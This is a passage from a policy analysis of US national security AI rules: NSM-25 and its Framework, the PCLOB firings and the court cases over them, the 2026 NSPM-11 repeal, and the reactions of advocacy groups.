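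In decisions about admitting people to the country, the Framework prohibited AI only from making the "final determination". It allowed the tool's use even if an officer refused entry 40 seconds after the tool produced a score of 94, provided CBP had followed the minimum practices it had not waived. It did not require the officer to find any evidence besides the score.

The two rulebooks differed most in what happens to the traveler next. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them and to give them a way to contact the agency. Where practicable, agencies also had to offer a human review and, in many cases, the chance to opt out of the AI. Under the Framework, a CBP officer who was denied a promotion with the help of software would normally be entitled to notice that AI was involved and a chance to dispute the decision, but a traveler whom that officer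 refused entry with the help of software was entitled to neither.

Toomey called this "a huge hole". He argued that secrecy may change the timing and content of a notice without removing the need for one. Some notices can justifiably be withheld or delayed because they could warn a terrorist that the government is watching, and M-24-10 already allowed agencies to delay them during an active investigation. But that risk does not justify denying notice to a student whom the tool has wrongly marked as likely to overstay a visa.

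Toomey also said that the memorandum does not mention redress. That is correct, but the Framework does mention it. Agencies "should" consider having their oversight officials make sure that procedures exist to "receive, investigate, respond to, and redress complaints" about AI. If DHS set up such a procedure, the traveler could use it, but would first have to suspect that AI was involved.

Neither rulebook would have made it much easier to go to court. The White House stated that the memorandum created no legally enforceable rights, the Framework carried the same disclaimer, and M-24-10 also created no rights for the public. A traveler could still sue under the Constitution or an ordinary statute, but under M-24-10 the traveler would at least have learned that an algorithm was involved.

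## Oversight by the agencies themselves, and the repeal of the memorandum

A traveler with no notice, no appeal and little chance in court would have had to rely on government officials to recognize that the airport tool was unfair. NSM-25 and the Framework gave that job to quite a few officials, all of whom worked for the executive branch.

### Who was supposed to check

Each agency that NSM-25 covered had to have an AI governance board and a chief AI officer to coordinate its use of AI and manage the risks, according to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*. The chief AI officer's two duties can conflict, because the same official who was trying to get the airport tool into service could also decide whether to waive its bias test. Board members might object, but they answered to the same department head.

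Privacy and civil liberties officers were the likeliest source of resistance, but they could not veto a waiver.

The memorandum also required the chief AI officers of eleven agencies to form a coordination group, which Miller and Lennett describe as a body for harmonizing policies and developing good practice. Several department heads had to report to the president every year for at least five years on what they had done under the memorandum. The heads of DHS and the Justice Department were not among them, though the director of national intelligence reported for the intelligence agencies, which include parts of both departments.

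Patrick Toomey of the ACLU objected that national security agencies "must not be left to police themselves", much as the July 2024 coalition letter had argued. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, reached the same view a day after the release. Its *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) called the oversight mostly internal, with no clear requirement for an independent mechanism.

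### Insiders or outsiders?

Insiders do have advantages. They already hold clearances and can examine a system before it goes into use, while outsiders have to ask for documents and often negotiate over them. Insiders may also know more about the technology. The PCLOB, the counterterrorism watchdog that CDT wanted to copy, had 25 staff at the end of 2023 and identified only one as a technologist, according to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. DHS was planning to hire an "AI Corps" of 50.

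The PCLOB was also slow. Since Congress created it in 2007, it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-up assessments. An agency that changes its software every few weeks could have replaced a system before the board finished reviewing it. A department head can also order staff to switch a system off, which the PCLOB could never do.

These internal checks help little if the officials running them would rather not find a problem. Just Security argued that agency leaders often sideline civil liberties offices, and that determined lawyers can interpret a safeguard away without outside scrutiny. The article cited surveillance, watchlists and travel vetting as areas where internal checks had repeatedly fallen short. It did not measure how often they failed, but officials have a clear incentive to overlook problems. A privacy officer who holds up the airport tool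 will soon face objections from colleagues, while the travelers it wrongly flags may never know enough to complain.

The article treated the PCLOB's small size as a reason to build something bigger. Congress could expand the board or create a new body, which would:

- review every use of AI in national security systems, from the decision to deploy it through any later changes;
- examine discrimination as well as privacy, since the PCLOB's public reports had not focused on civil rights;
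- see training data, test results and models, and subpoena the companies that built them through the attorney general;
- receive notice of each existing or planned system from a senior official in the agency;
- recommend that an agency stop using a system if the need for it did not meaningfully outweigh the risks;
- push to declassify its own reports.

Members of the new body would work full-time. At the PCLOB, only the chair did, which may be one reason that just one member had ever served a full six-year term. The new body would also need far more money than the PCLOB, which had $12.3 million in 2023, while the inspector general of DHS alone had $214.9 million.

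This design keeps the internal officials and gives an outside body the power to check their work, which seems better than having only one or the other. But it depends on the outside body staying independent of the president.

### What happened to the PCLOB

Two days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump told the PCLOB's Democratic members to resign by the next day or lose their jobs. CDT's chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, called this an "effort to shoot the watchdog". CDT's *January U.S. Newsletter* warned that removing the members would leave the board without the quorum it needed to open investigations and issue reports.

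Trump went ahead with the firings on 27 January. The Democratic chair was already due to leave, so firing the other two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, left one Republican on a board designed for five members. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, but its staff could continue work the members had already approved.

Nojeim, who works for CDT, and Lorenzo Perez (2025) wrote in *Trump's Sacking of PCLOB Members Threatens Data Privacy* that the firings made the board "impotent as an oversight body". Givens, also of CDT, told Defense One (2025) that Congress had created the PCLOB to oversee activities where secrecy leaves people most exposed to abuse. CDT also argued that weakening the board could hurt business as well as privacy, because the board has a part in an agreement that lets companies move personal data from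 the European Union to the United States. In February, CDT signed a coalition letter (Brennan Center, 2025) that urged Congress to restore the board's independence and to do more oversight itself.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025, federal judge Reggie Walton ruled that the firings were illegal, but an appeals court suspended the order to reinstate them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the appeals court reasoned that the president can normally fire such officials at will, and that the law creating the board did not clearly limit that power.

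The D.C. Circuit (2025) also argued that wrongly shielding officials from the president's control cuts a link between the people and the leader they elected. This is probably the most serious argument against independent overseers, because voters can remove a president who abuses surveillance but not a board member. However, voters first need to learn about the abuse, and the PCLOB was one of the few reliable ways for them to do so when programs were secret.

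The appeals court paused the case in October 2025 to wait for a Supreme Court ruling about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The Supreme Court ruled for Trump on 29 June 2026. According to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*, the ruling gives presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The PCLOB case was apparently still open in November, when James (2026) argued for the board on behalf of the Brennan Center in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

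The board still exists, but PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report dated 2 April, lists Beth Williams as its only member. Williams, who served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term, has defended working this way. In October 2024, before the firings, the board adopted a policy for periods without a quorum. Williams said it allowed staff to keep producing and publishing substantive work "as long as one member remains".

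The April report supported the government's surveillance powers, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, dismissed it as a call for more warrantless spying on Americans. A finding in the government's favor carries less weight when the president has removed the members most likely to dissent, though the staff may have judged the program fairly.

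The Supreme Court's ruling complicates the remedy Laperruque proposed for CDT, a bipartisan AI Oversight Board inside the executive branch, because a new president could presumably fire half its members on taking office. Congress could still guarantee the board money and access to records, and require it to publish. But to protect the members from being fired, Congress might have to put the board in the legislative branch, which would give agencies more reason to resist handing over secrets.

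### What NSPM-11 repealed

Trump signed the new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". This one-sentence repeal does not name the Framework, but NSM-25 had ordered the Framework, so it is hard to see how "associated guidance" could exclude it.

The repeal of the memorandum ended the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses, along with the minimum practices, the inventories and the waiver counts. Some departments may have kept their own rules for a while, because NSPM-11 directed them to update their policies only after new government-wide guidance came out.

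OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had 90 days, until 3 September, to write that guidance. Under NSPM-11, the guidance had to include reporting requirements and follow the rules for ordinary federal AI, by then set out in OMB's Memo M-25-21, as closely as possible "to the extent appropriate". The guidance could restore some safeguards, but NSPM-11 did not specify which. It also ordered a new classified annex.

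NSPM-11 bars agencies from developing or using AI to censor speech, build in "ideological bias" or carry out unlawful or unauthorized surveillance. The ban on censorship is in one respect stricter than the Framework's, which covered only *unlawful* suppression of speech. The ban on surveillance mostly repeats agencies' existing duty to obey the law.

The airport tool shows how much narrower these limits are. The Framework would have prohibited CBP from adding 30 points to a traveler's score solely for criticizing American foreign policy. Under NSPM-11, CBP could argue that it has not censored anyone, since the posts are still online. NSPM-11 has no rule against scoring travelers for looking nervous or letting software make the final decision to refuse entry. It requires rigorous testing for security and reliability, but not a comparison of error rates between ethnic groups, and "ideological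 bias" is a different problem from unequal error rates. The Constitution and ordinary statutes still apply.

NSPM-11 set no new limit on weapons. It gave the defense secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and required annual reviews after that. The update had to respect the chain of command. The memorandum did not repeat the Framework's rule about keeping a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear weapons.

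NSPM-11 also weakened a check from outside government. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 required agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable a system they depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year to keep a contractor, whereas waivers under NSM-25 let them skip a safeguard.

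Elected officials have just repealed their own list of prohibited AI uses. This weakens the otherwise reasonable argument that they, rather than a software company, should decide how the military uses AI.

### Did the old rules slow anything down?

The White House's *Fact Sheet* called NSM-25 "an outdated document that burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and blamed it for leaving the military dependent on single suppliers. NSPM-11 criticized "undue bureaucracy".

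The complaint is plausible, but neither document names a system that the rules delayed or a useful project that they stopped. In May 2026, while NSM-25 was still formally in force, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, which the fact sheet presents as an achievement. Agencies may have already stopped taking the memorandum seriously, since Trump had ordered officials in January 2025 to undo Biden's AI measures. If so, the rules were not much of a burden by the time they were repealed.

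### How outsiders judged the replacement

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of claiming to support rights without telling agencies how to protect them. EPIC also objected to the phrase "American citizens" in the passages on privacy, because permanent residents and other noncitizens in the country have constitutional rights too. Although a memorandum cannot take those rights away, it can affect whose privacy officials consider when they set up a system.

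Two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, were more favorable in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, saw Trump's memorandum as an attempt to require both speed and safeguards. The government depends on AI that it did not build, so it needs its own tests and firm contracts before it can trust the technology. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change" because both memorandums made human commanders responsible for what AI does.

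In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco quotes Brad Carson, president of the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praising the practical measures on technical talent, secure computing, testing and autonomous weapons. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counted the surveillance ban among signs that the administration was becoming more careful. That is true compared with Trump's first AI orders, but much less true compared with NSM-25.

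These verdicts concern different parts of the policy, so they conflict less than they seem to. NSPM-11 does a lot for a commander who wants a reliable targeting system, providing testing methods, a test range and a supplier who cannot switch the system off, but almost nothing for a traveler whom the airport tool has wrongly flagged. Horowitz also doubted whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy, and a policy that leaves accountability to the chain of command depends heavily on that trust.

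Both fellows wanted Congress to act. Nguyen wanted lawmakers to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into the coming defense and intelligence bills, including the surveillance ban, the revised weapons rules and money for independent evaluation. ARI was also pressing for stronger AI provisions in the annual defense bill. A law would at least be harder to repeal than a presidential memorandum. But codifying NSPM-11 would not restore the Framework's protections for travelers, and because the ban covers only unlawful surveillance, it would do little until Congress decides which surveillance is lawful.

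### CDT and the other secret framework

CDT may not have published a response to NSPM-11. In September 2026 it helped lead a campaign over a separate secret policy, which is easy to confuse with NSPM-11 because the White House also calls it a framework. That policy sets out how the government reviews companies' most powerful models before release, under an executive order of June 2026, and companies take part voluntarily. It does not cover how agencies use AI, so CBP could still use a model that passed the review to score travelers unfairly.

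The White House finished the framework in August and showed it to a select group of technology companies but not to the public. On 9 September, 28 organizations asked for its release in a letter organized by CDT and ARI. In *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*, Rocco described the framework as the only federal check on AI models before deployment and said that Congress needed to see it while debating AI laws.

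The signatories included the consumer group Public Citizen, the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which had worried in 2024 that NSM-25's guardrails might go too far. According to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, they argued that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government. They also thought it could entrench the biggest AI companies, because the administration had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. R Street wants light regulation, but it has as much reason as CDT to object to rules that only the largest firms can read.

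Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the legal reasoning behind it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.
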